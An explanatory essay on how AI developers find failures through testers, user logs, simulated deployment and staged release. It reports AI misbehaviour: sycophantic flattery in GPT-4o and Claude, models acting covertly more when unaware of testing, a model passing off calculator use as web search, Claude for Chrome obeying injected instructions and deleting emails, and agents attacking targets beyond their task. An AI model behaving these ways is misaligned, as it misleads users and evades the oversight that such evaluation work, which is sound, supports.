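Conversations with real users also show which ordinary topics cause trouble. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, leaving about 639,000. In about 38,000 of these, the user wanted advice on what to do in their own life. A classifier then checked for *sycophancy*, or excessive agreement and praise, such as telling a user that their partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only one side.

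| Conversations asking for guidance | Share with sycophancy |
|---|---|
| All topics | 9% |
| Relationships | 25% |
| Spirituality | 38% |

Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones. Chance can't explain much of this difference, since the sample included about 4,500 conversations about relationships. Classifier error might explain more. The researchers checked some of the classifier's decisions by hand, but only on conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, and those may be unusual.

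Anthropic suggests that Claude was more sycophantic about relationships partly because users argued with it more often. They pushed back in 21% of these conversations, compared with 15% on average in other areas. Across all topics, the sycophancy rate was 18% with pushback and 9% without. At those rates, the extra pushback would add only about half a percentage point, so most of the gap must have another cause. Perhaps Claude gives in more easily to pushback about relationships.

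Anthropic used the patterns it found to write artificial conversations for training newer models. It then tested those models on the beginnings of real user conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic in conversations about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, although Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

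### Five hundred testers and one day's traffic

Suppose a chatbot fails dangerously in 1 of every 100,000 conversations. The developer could hire 500 testers to hold 40 conversations each, 20,000 in all, or search one day's traffic of 10 million conversations. The chance that the failure occurs at least once in n conversations is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ.

| Where the developer looks | Conversations | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
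|---|---|---|---|
| Testers who talk like ordinary users | 20,000 | 0.2 | 18% |
| Testers 15 times as likely to trigger the failure | 20,000 | 3 | 95% |
| A random 1% of the day's traffic | 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| The whole day's traffic | 10 million | 100 | almost 100% |

Testers who talk like ordinary users will probably find nothing, and by the rule of three, that result would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 6,700. Testers who know where to look can do far better, and nobody is hurt when they find a failure. With customer conversations, about 100 people have already encountered the failure by the time the developer has the day's logs.

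The developer still has to find those 100 conversations. A classifier that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1 harmless conversation in 1,000 would flag 80 real failures and about 10,000 harmless conversations. A reviewer would have to read about 126 flagged conversations to find each real failure.

A system like Clio might not show the failure at all, because it protects users' privacy by showing only clusters above a minimum size. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of Clio's privacy, gives 50 conversations as an example of that minimum. This failure would occur about ten times in a sample of a million conversations, so the system would discard those conversations or merge them into a larger cluster.

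### Failures that take weeks

The calculation assumes that every conversation is equally likely to go wrong, regardless of what came before, but some failures depend on a long history. A chatbot might agree slightly more each evening with a man who thinks his neighbours are spying on him. Twenty testers who each spend an hour with the chatbot would match his total time over 20 one-hour evenings, but none of them would see the agreement grow from one evening to the next. Flattery, which led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025, may also do more harm over weeks than in any single reply.

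OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can break down in long conversations, and that it is still researching how to make them work across several conversations. It has since built tests from long, difficult conversations based on real situations, and estimated that its models at the time stayed over 95% reliable in them. That result is encouraging for single long conversations, but it doesn't cover users who return to the same problem in a new conversation every evening.

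Failures that develop slowly can also go unnoticed in logs. OpenAI notes that signs of risk may be spread over many messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations. A classifier that reads each conversation separately may find nothing wrong with any of them. Anthropic Insights draws a new random sample for each study and does not support research that follows people over time. Such research would reveal more about slow failures, but it would also make people easier to identify.

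### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Researchers call the ability to tell a test from real use *evaluation awareness*. Needham and colleagues measured it in 2025 by showing nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asking which were tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best result was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents at work. The score, called AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1.

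Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their company's older ones. These scores can't be compared directly with the 2025 ones, because the researchers used different transcripts and picked the most revealing questions for each model. They also asked the models outright, so the scores don't measure how often a model would consider the question unprompted.

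The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, in which researchers altered a model's written reasoning. The model acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed thoughts about being in a test, and less often when they added such thoughts. In *Value Leakage* (2026), nearly all models showed less bias when told that a prompt was part of an evaluation. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on what they did. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), earlier experiments found effects that varied between models in size and even direction.

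A developer therefore can't apply a standard correction to its test results. It also can't assume that a model that doesn't mention a test is unaware of it, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out. *A Calibrated Instrument* also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should take the model's evaluation awareness into account.

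### Tests built from real conversations

One remedy is to make tests out of real traffic. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last reply from each and has the unreleased model write a new one. A classifier then flags bad behaviour in the new replies, and the share flagged is the forecast of the new model's rate of bad behaviour. After the release, OpenAI runs the same classifier on real traffic to check the forecast.

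The replayed conversations looked real to GPT-5.2. When OpenAI asked it to sort transcripts, it labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of transcripts from each traditional test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that the model recognised the traditional tests from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Some of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who wanted help with their homework.

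The study covers about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of bad behaviour, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7. OpenAI also has a set of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases where a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, forecasts based on the replayed conversations got the direction right 12 times, compared with 7 times for those based on the difficult prompts.

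The method did less well when compared with simply assuming that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, the replayed conversations gave a better forecast than the previous model's rates in 11 of 20 categories, and were no better on average. They were more useful where behaviour had changed substantially, giving the better forecast in 8 of 11 categories. A developer most needs to know about these changes, but can't tell in advance which categories they will affect.

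The worst forecasting error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the test environment and the real one, which they expect engineers can reduce. The method would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it, though OpenAI worked this out only afterwards.

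OpenAI revised its GPT-5.4 forecasts after releasing the model, but before its team had looked at the results. A more serious weakness is that the same classifier produces both the forecast and the result. If it misses half of all lies in both, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly even though the true rate is twice as high.

Agents are harder to replay, because an unreleased model with access to live systems could delete real files or leak real data. OpenAI instead had another model imitate the tools' responses, using 120,000 coding tasks from its own employees. When the imitating model had access to the original code and past tool responses, a model checking for imitation did no better than chance.

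Replaying a conversation doesn't expose customers to the new model's mistakes, so it provides evidence about ordinary use at very little extra risk. But the conversations come from customers using an earlier model, who may not ask a more capable one for the same things. Replaying also misses rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect to measure anything that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If each conversation in the earlier example contained ten replies, and the dangerous failure occurred in only one reply per affected conversation, it would occur in 1 in a million replies, which is below that limit.

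### What the logs leave out

Users whose conversations are studied may differ from those whose conversations are left out. OpenAI's study used only conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. It left out business customers, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file. Anthropic's studies also leave out business customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a system that looks for misuse by businesses but stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. A model that handles a bank's loan applications could therefore make mistakes that never appear in its developer's published failure rates.

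Users can also leave a chatbot for good after it gives them terrible advice, and the log then ends as it would after a good answer. If the users with the worst experiences leave first, the failure rate may fall even though the model hasn't improved.

Harm often happens outside the conversations that are logged. Anthropic's researchers could see that 22% of people asking for guidance mentioned other sources of support, such as friends or professionals, but not whether Claude changed anyone's mind. Researchers in the Oxford medical trial could check what people decided after the conversation by asking them, and Anthropic suggests follow-up interviews to learn what logs don't show. When a chatbot helps someone write a scam, the log has no conversation with the person who loses money to it.

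Logs can reveal organised misuse that a single test session would miss. In 2024 Anthropic found a network of automated accounts using Claude to write spam for search engines, although no individual conversation broke its rules. But logs show only what people have already tried. Ten million conversations might not include one virologist determined to get past the safeguards, so finding no dangerous answers in them is very weak evidence about what such a person could achieve. A developer can test this before release by hiring a virologist to try to get past the safeguards.

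## AI releases in which testers and users saw different failures

In April 2025, OpenAI had to choose between conflicting evidence from trained testers and ordinary users before releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT.

### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked the update. Automated tests, or "offline evaluations", scored the model on maths, coding, conversation and personality. Safety tests mostly checked whether a malicious user could get harmful help from the model, and also covered questions about subjects such as suicide. In-house experts talked to the model at length in sessions the company calls "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to randomly chosen users while the rest kept the old one. The company compared how often people clicked thumbs up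 or thumbs down, which answers they preferred side by side, and how they used the product.

The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some experts said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and some experts were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because a few testers had a bad feeling about it. It released the update, which reached all users by Friday 25 April.

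Users soon posted examples of ChatGPT's responses, some of which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects. ChatGPT praised a plan to sell "shit on a stick". When someone said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, it told them it was proud of them for speaking their truth. Another user said that after an hour of conversation, it insisted they were a divine messenger.

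On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version of the model, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In that statement OpenAI thanks "everyone who's spoken up", but it was also monitoring usage and internal signals over the weekend, so it is unclear how much public complaints contributed to the discovery of the problem.

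### Why approval hid the fault

OpenAI trained the updated model with an additional *reward signal* based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a prompt, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI also uses signals that measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety.

Using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

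A made-up example shows how adding a useful signal can do this. Someone asks whether to leave a steady job to sell candles. A candid answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If approval counts for a share w of the total, the scores are

candid answer: 8(1 − w) + 5w = 8 − 3w

flattering answer: 6(1 − w) + 9w = 6 + 3w

Training favours the candid answer as long as w is below one third. Above that, it favours flattery, even though the main signal still scores the candid answer higher.

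The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this because it measured users' approval through thumbs-up clicks, and OpenAI had already trained the model partly to earn that approval.

An average can also hide harm to a minority. Suppose flattery is dangerous in 2% of conversations, such as those with people who have stopped taking their medication. The new version raises approval from 70% to 73% in the other 98% of conversations and lowers it from 70% to 40% in the dangerous 2%. Overall approval still rises, to 72.3%. A larger A/B test would measure that 72.3% more precisely but would not make it a better measure of safety.

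User approval might not fall in dangerous conversations. A person who wants to stop taking their medication may be delighted to hear that it's a brave decision. Georgetown Law cites a 2023 Anthropic study in which preference models, trained to predict what people will like, often chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a more accurate one. Users also click before most of the harm appears. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

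### Why the testers missed it

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's written rules for its models discouraged it, but no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI had not yet added its research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, to that process. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users rather than on users such as a lonely person asking for reassurance.

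The testers may also have had an outdated idea of what people used ChatGPT for. OpenAI said that people had begun to use it for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus. A tester who mostly asks for help with code and emails is less likely to see flattery do harm.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process and to give hands-on testing more weight. Testers' impressions alone could now block a release over behaviour problems, including deception and personality, even if the A/B test looked good. In some cases volunteers would also try a version in an "alpha" phase before release. OpenAI said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that the company had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged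 for anyone independent to verify them.

The people who complained in public came from the same population as those who had liked the update in the A/B test, so the case does not simply show that the experts were right and the users wrong. The conversations that users posted showed exactly what went wrong, which a click of approval or disapproval could not do. The experts' warning was also vague. OpenAI might have turned it into a test, for example by giving the model the same bad essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and comparing the praise.

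The case also doesn't show how reliable vibe checks are. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it hasn't said whether its experts had doubts about the others. If they thought every update felt slightly off, ignoring their doubts in April was a more understandable mistake.

### Anthropic's browser agent

In August 2025 Anthropic had clearer warnings about Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Claude read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms for the user. The main danger is *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email and the model obeys them as if they came from the user.

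Anthropic's staff used early versions of Claude for Chrome to manage calendars and expense reports. According to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, the company's red teamers also tried 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack, and ran a smaller set of four browser-specific attack types.

| Test | Attacks that succeeded, without the new defences | With the new defences |
|---|---|---|
| 123 test cases | 23.6% | 11.2% |
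| Four browser-specific attack types | 35.7% | 0% |

In one attack that succeeded before the new defences, Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. The testers used an "autonomous mode" in which Claude asks for permission less often, so attacks might succeed less often for someone who approves each risky step.

Anthropic decided that its Claude extension for Chrome was not ready for general release and offered it to 1,000 subscribers on its Max plan. These subscribers paid $100 or $200 a month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025).

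Anthropic wanted them because its own tests couldn't reproduce what people ask for, which sites they visit and how malicious content appears there. The risk to a user depends on two quantities:

successful attacks per page = attacks per page × share of attacks that succeed

Red teamers can estimate how often attacks succeed by attacking the model themselves, but estimating how often users encounter attacks requires data from real browsing. Suppose that 1,000 users each let Claude open 50 pages a day for 30 days, and that one page in 100,000 contains an attack. They would encounter 15 attacks in 1.5 million pages, and at the red-team success rate of 11.2%, one or two would succeed. If one page in 1,000 contained an attack, 100 times as many would succeed at the same rate.

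A small pilot may underestimate how often criminals will attack a product once it is widely used. Few criminals would bother to write an attack for a product with 1,000 users, but they might for one with 10 million.

Anthropic limited the pilot to reduce risk, asking for participants whose computers were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. It blocked Claude from some types of sites, including financial services, and required it to ask before buying, publishing or sharing personal data. Users chose which sites Claude could access, and Anthropic advised them to avoid those with legal or medical information. These precautions probably prevented some harm, but they also excluded many of the sites where a successful attack would do the most damage.

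In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, the software developer Willison (2025) credited Anthropic with devoting most of its announcement to the risks. Two days earlier, he had written that he expected the whole idea of such a browser extension to be "fatally flawed". His concern was reasonable, since one attack in nine still succeeded.

Anthropic has since opened the extension to all Max subscribers and reported results from a different test, in which an automated attacker combines known techniques and adapts its attempts. The success rate against Claude Sonnet 4 was 10.7% with the original safeguards and 2.0% with improved ones. For the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 7.6% and 1.4%. These rates can't be compared with the earlier 11.2%, but the improved safeguards cut successful attacks in the new test by about four-fifths.

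Anthropic acknowledges that even a 1% success rate is a meaningful risk. If each attack independently had a 1.4% chance of success, someone who tried 50 attacks would have about even odds of succeeding at least once.

Anthropic attributes its progress to training, better detection of malicious instructions, and human red teamers, who it says consistently find more creative attacks than automated systems. It doesn't say what the 1,000 customers contributed. They may have revealed attacks nobody at Anthropic had thought of, or encountered hardly any attacks. The published evidence shows only that trained testers found a serious weakness early enough for Anthropic to restrict the release.

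### Bing's long conversations

Microsoft had run a much larger preview in February 2023, when it added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Within two weeks, the company had given access to more than a million people from 169 countries, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing preview experience arrives on Bing and Edge Mobile apps* (2023).

Most testers of the new Bing were members of the public, and 71% of them gave the new search and answers a thumbs-up. Neowin's *71% users upvoted AI-powered responses by the new Bing* reported that some users also received "truly unhinged responses" during the first week. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* acknowledged that in chats of 15 or more questions, Bing could repeat itself or answer in a tone the company had not intended. A few chats had lasted two hours, and Microsoft thought that long chats confused the model about which question it was answering.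 It also thought the model sometimes imitated the user's tone.

Microsoft's post doesn't describe its earlier tests, so we can't tell whether its staff had seen this behaviour. But Microsoft admitted that it had not fully envisioned people using the chatbot for "social entertainment". A person testing a search engine would normally ask a few questions and stop after getting an answer.

Microsoft kept the preview open, limited the length of chats, and considered adding a button to start afresh. After a month, users had held more than 45 million chats, at roughly three per session, according to Mehdi in *The New Bing and Edge*. If only one in 1,000 of those roughly 15 million sessions had reached 15 questions, there would have been about 15,000 such sessions.

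The 71% approval rating was weak evidence about long chats because it applied to search and answers. Even if ratings had covered every session equally and everyone in a long session had clicked thumbs down, approval would have dropped only to 70.9%.

Microsoft argued that it could not develop a product like Bing's chat "solely in the lab", and Microsoft (2023) later called the preview critical to its success. Users did reveal that the length of the chat was an important condition, one the company had not adequately controlled. But Microsoft probably didn't need a million users to find this. Google had learned from a few dozen volunteers that commuters stop watching the road, and a few dozen people told to talk to Bing for fun all evening might have been enough. Once Microsoft knew that length mattered, paid testers could test for it by holding two-hour conversations.

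### Models that can break into networks

Some failures are too dangerous to look for in a public preview. In 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to selected organisations. OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted experts, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Selected users can learn how much such a model helps in their own work. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, for example, describes an effort to apply the newest models to cyber defence across government.

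The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, uses *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks built by experts, to measure what the models can do as attackers. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

The institute then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberate way in. It tested three OpenAI models there, including a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. Constantin (2026) gives the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

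| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A dozen runs are far too few to measure a crash rate, but a single genuine success is enough to show that a model can do something. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, 12 successes in 12 runs mean with 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed at least 78% of the time under the same conditions.

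Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had turned off the model's safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. Those conditions favoured the model, so its success doesn't show that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real company.

Trained testers at the security company Irregular also found a large improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on the company's hard challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra, though neither model solved any of the most difficult ones. The jump looks less abrupt than on Zero Energy, where GPT-5.6 Sol always failed and GPT-6 Astra always succeeded, probably because Irregular used many tasks of varying difficulty.

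A failed run is weaker evidence than a successful one. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that models can do more when testers raise the limit on computing power, so an older model that failed might succeed with a higher limit. Successful runs can also mislead. In July the institute reported cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, so someone has to check that a model really broke into the network.

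### Why customers cannot do this test

If customers ran this test on real networks, the owners of those networks would be the bystanders at risk. One successful attempt could expose a hospital's records or shut down a factory. A successful attempt in a simulated network harms nobody, as with the dummy files in the office example.

Results from ordinary use would also be ambiguous. If no customer uses the model to break into anything, the model may be incapable of it, its safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried, as with the virologist missing from the chat logs. Testers can separate these explanations by turning the safeguards off and telling the model to attack. A developer that turned the safeguards off for customers would give the capability to any criminal among them.

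The AI Security Institute used similar reasoning when it tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets outside its assigned task. According to *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the institute turned off the model's filters to see what the model would attempt without them, and simulated every action so that none affected the outside world.

The AI Security Institute learned in July 2026 that trained testers can also endanger bystanders. During one of its evaluations, AI agents with internet access acted against real people outside the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that this caused no real-world harm. Still, trained testers can measure a dangerous capability safely only if the model cannot get out of the test. The institute paused its riskiest evaluations, restricted internet access and began to monitor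 tests as they ran. It had resumed most of its work by October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had already announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra met the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking, which requires stronger safeguards before release. Two days later OpenAI released the model with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections. The institute's results on Zero Energy supported the Critical rating but couldn't show whether those protections work. Red teamers can try to get past the protections before release, but a developer can learn how often real criminals try, and how often they succeed, only from use after release.

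### The cases nobody hears about

These four cases are a poor guide to how often testers or users are right, since they became public partly because of how they turned out. Suppose a company's testers find 18 of 20 dangerous faults before release, and engineers fix them without announcing it. The other two reach customers and make the news. Outsiders then know only about the two faults the testers missed, even though the testers caught 90%. Outsiders also won't hear about faults that users reveal in a small A/B test if the company cancels the update and says nothing.

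The GPT-4o case is public because OpenAI overruled a warning from its experts and the update went badly. Few people outside the company would have heard of the update if OpenAI had heeded the warning, and it would have had no reason to publish an explanation if it had overruled the warning and nothing had gone wrong.

Developers do publish some of the problems they catch before release. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a model still in development might reach the Critical threshold, and Anthropic published its 23.6% figure before the browser preview began. But companies choose which problems to announce, and a problem makes better publicity when the company has a working defence against it.

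A complete record of releases would show much better whether testers' doubts predict failures. Suppose a developer made 50 releases and its testers expressed doubts about ten. If four of those ten went wrong, compared with one of the other 40, the doubts would be a useful warning. If 16 of the other 40 also went wrong, the failure rate would be 40% in both groups, and the doubts would have no predictive value. Georgetown Law has asked what internal reports of sycophancy OpenAI received, including from expert testers, and what it did about them. The answers would help fill in such a record for OpenAI.

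## Staged release and the rules on who may test

In a *staged release*, the developer gives a product to successively larger groups and checks the results before moving to the next group. Suppose a fault harms 1 user in 10,000. On average, it would harm one person in a first group of 10,000 and ten in a second group of 100,000. A developer that finds the fault in either group can stop the release there. Releasing the product to ten million people at once could harm about 1,000 of them.

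### The order of the stages

A cautious developer starts where a failure hurts nobody and moves towards ordinary use.

| Stage | Who uses the product | What the developer can learn | A reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained test | Trained testers on a closed track, dummy files or a simulated network | Whether dangerous faults appear when someone looks for them | Any dangerous failure that engineers have not fixed |
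| Supervised use | Trained testers in real conditions | How the product copes with surroundings nobody can simulate | A supervisor prevents an injury, or misses a dangerous error |
| Small selected group | Hundreds or thousands of customers | What people use it for, and how closely they watch it | One serious injury or loss |
| Wider groups | Ever more customers | How often failures occur, and which rare ones remain | A failure rate above a limit set beforehand, or a new dangerous failure mode |

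Before a stage begins, the developer should write down the reasons that would justify stopping it. Once a launch date is near, it is tempting to explain away a bad result, as OpenAI did with its experts' doubts about GPT-4o. Each stage must also last long enough for harm to appear. For the Windows update that deleted files, two days without complaints would not have been long enough, because some people might not have opened the affected folder for months.

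### How Microsoft sizes its groups

Software companies have released products in stages for years, usually starting with their own employees. *Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019) describes two weaknesses of this approach at Microsoft. The early groups consist of volunteers who differ from most customers, and crash rates vary so much from week to week that a company can reliably detect only changes of perhaps 10% or more.

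They solve this by running an A/B test within each group, which they call a ring, so that a holiday or a busy week affects both halves equally.

| Ring | Users | Duration | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and employees who volunteer | Under 100 to several hundred | Days to a week | The feature works, and no serious bug worsens a key measurement by more than about 10% |
| Other employees | Hundreds to thousands | Up to a week | The same, and people do not use the product less |
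| Outside volunteers | Tens to hundreds of thousands | 2–4 weeks | The feature has its intended effect, and nothing important gets worse |
| General users | Hundreds of thousands to millions | 2–4 weeks or longer | A measured benefit, sometimes weighed against a loss elsewhere |

The number of users needed in each half depends on how small a change the company wants to detect:

n = 16σ² ÷ (Δ × μ)²

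Here μ is the average of the measurement, such as crashes per user; σ is its standard deviation (how much it varies between users); and Δ is the change to detect, as a fraction of the average. Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many users.

If 5% of users have a crash in a given week, detecting a 10% rise in that share would take about 30,000 users in each half of the test, more than either employee ring holds. Measurements that vary less between users take fewer users. For one crash measurement in Office 365, a week in the first ring was enough to detect a 10% change. A second week would have lowered the smallest detectable change only to about 8%, because most of the people in the ring had already joined.

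The formula also shows why this method is poor at detecting rare, serious faults. For a failure that affects 1 user in 10,000, detecting a 10% rise would take about 16 million users in each half. The Windows file deletions affected roughly 1 in 10,000 installations. In a ring of 100,000 volunteers, about five of the 50,000 people with the new version would have lost files, too few to noticeably change any average. A company therefore needs a second stopping rule for severe failures, such as halting the release after one confirmed report of lost data.

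Microsoft can react quickly to failures that do change the averages. Its system alerts engineers when a measurement crosses a set threshold, and can shut down a release automatically if the effect is "extremely harmful". Meta has a similar system. According to *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026), engineers there can also look up how often each automatic check has raised a false alarm or missed a real problem.

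Microsoft's engineers first check that each half of the ring is the expected size. If 50,000 people should have the new version and only 48,000 appear in the data, the missing 2,000 may be people whose program failed before it could send any data.

Comparing the halves can also show when users' comments are misleading. In 2017 the Word team tried a new default view on Android phones, which made documents easier to edit. Most of the volunteers who commented said they really liked it, but use rose only among people who edited documents, about 30% of the ring, and fell among those who just read them. People also switched out of the default view within five seconds 13% more often. The team redesigned the feature. This was a usability problem, but a company that relies on its keenest testers could overlook harm to the quieter majority in the same way.

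### How much use a clean record justifies

Microsoft's rules suit products that fail often enough for the developer to count the failures. When a product should almost never fail, the developer has to decide how far to enlarge the group without having seen any failures.

Test flights are too few to justify confidence in an aircraft type for its whole life. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights, while test flights before certification might number only about 1,000. Those tests may justify confidence in the first six months of service, when only a few aircraft are flying, and those six months can then help to justify confidence in the next six, with a larger fleet.

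*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) turns this idea into a calculation for automated vehicles. The calculation starts with a prior belief based on simulations, closed-track tests and the quality of the engineering. In the simplest version, this belief is a probability P that the vehicle has no fault that could ever cause a mishap.

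With probability 1 − P, then, it does have such a fault. Let x be the chance that a faulty vehicle would have come through all its use so far without a mishap, and let k be the planned future use divided by the past use. A faulty vehicle would come through both periods with probability x¹⁺ᵏ. Given a clean record so far, the chance of no mishap in the next period is

(P + (1 − P) × x¹⁺ᵏ) ÷ (P + (1 − P) × x)

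The denominator is the chance of the clean record so far, and the numerator is the chance of that record continuing through the next period. Nobody knows x, so Bishop and colleagues use the value that makes the answer lowest. The worst case is a fault that causes mishaps moderately often, because one that causes them frequently would probably have caused one already, and one that hardly ever causes them will probably not cause one in the next period. If P is 90% and the developer plans five times as much use as before, the answer is lowest when x is about 0.7, and the chance of no mishap is then 94%.

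The table gives the prior belief a developer would need.

| Future use, as a multiple of past use | For 90% confidence of no mishap | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

A developer that is only 67% sure of the product can justify doubling the product's total use. To justify a hundredfold increase, the developer must have been almost as confident before the trial as it wants to be afterwards, so the trial has added very little confidence.

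Bishop and colleagues apply this to a small fleet of test cars that each drive 10,000 km a month. The developer is 80% confident in the cars and wants at least a 90% chance of no mishap in each new period. According to the table, the developer may then plan three times as much driving as the cars have already done.

| Month | Cars | Clean car-months by the end | Car-months that this permits next |
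|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 39 |

After the third month, the nine cars could continue for another 4.3 months, or the developer could add more cars and use up the 39 car-months sooner. Only the first month depends entirely on the prior belief, because there is no record yet. In the worst case, that month has a 20% chance of a mishap.

The example assumes 80% confidence that the car's accident rate is no more than one per 100 million km, because no developer could honestly claim an 80% chance that a car driving in city traffic has no dangerous fault at all. A car that good would have only about a 1% chance of an accident in the first 100 car-months, or a million km, so treating it as faultless changes little. The approximation becomes inaccurate over longer distances.

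The weakest part is the prior belief. Bishop and colleagues cite two cases from spaceflight in which engineers also had good reason to be confident. Early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight, and the first version of the Ariane 5's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. If the developer in the example should have been only 50% confident in its cars, the same threefold steps could each carry a risk of about 30% instead of 10%.

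The method also has a strict stopping rule, since a single mishap invalidates the argument for continuing. This is reasonable early on, because if a car is meant to have fewer than one serious accident in 100 million km, an accident in the first 100,000 km strongly suggests that something is wrong. But a fleet of millions will eventually have accidents even if the cars are as safe as intended, and by then the developer needs ordinary accident statistics.

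### What an update does to the record

The calculation assumes that the car stays the same, whereas developers of driver assistance and AI models change their products every few weeks.

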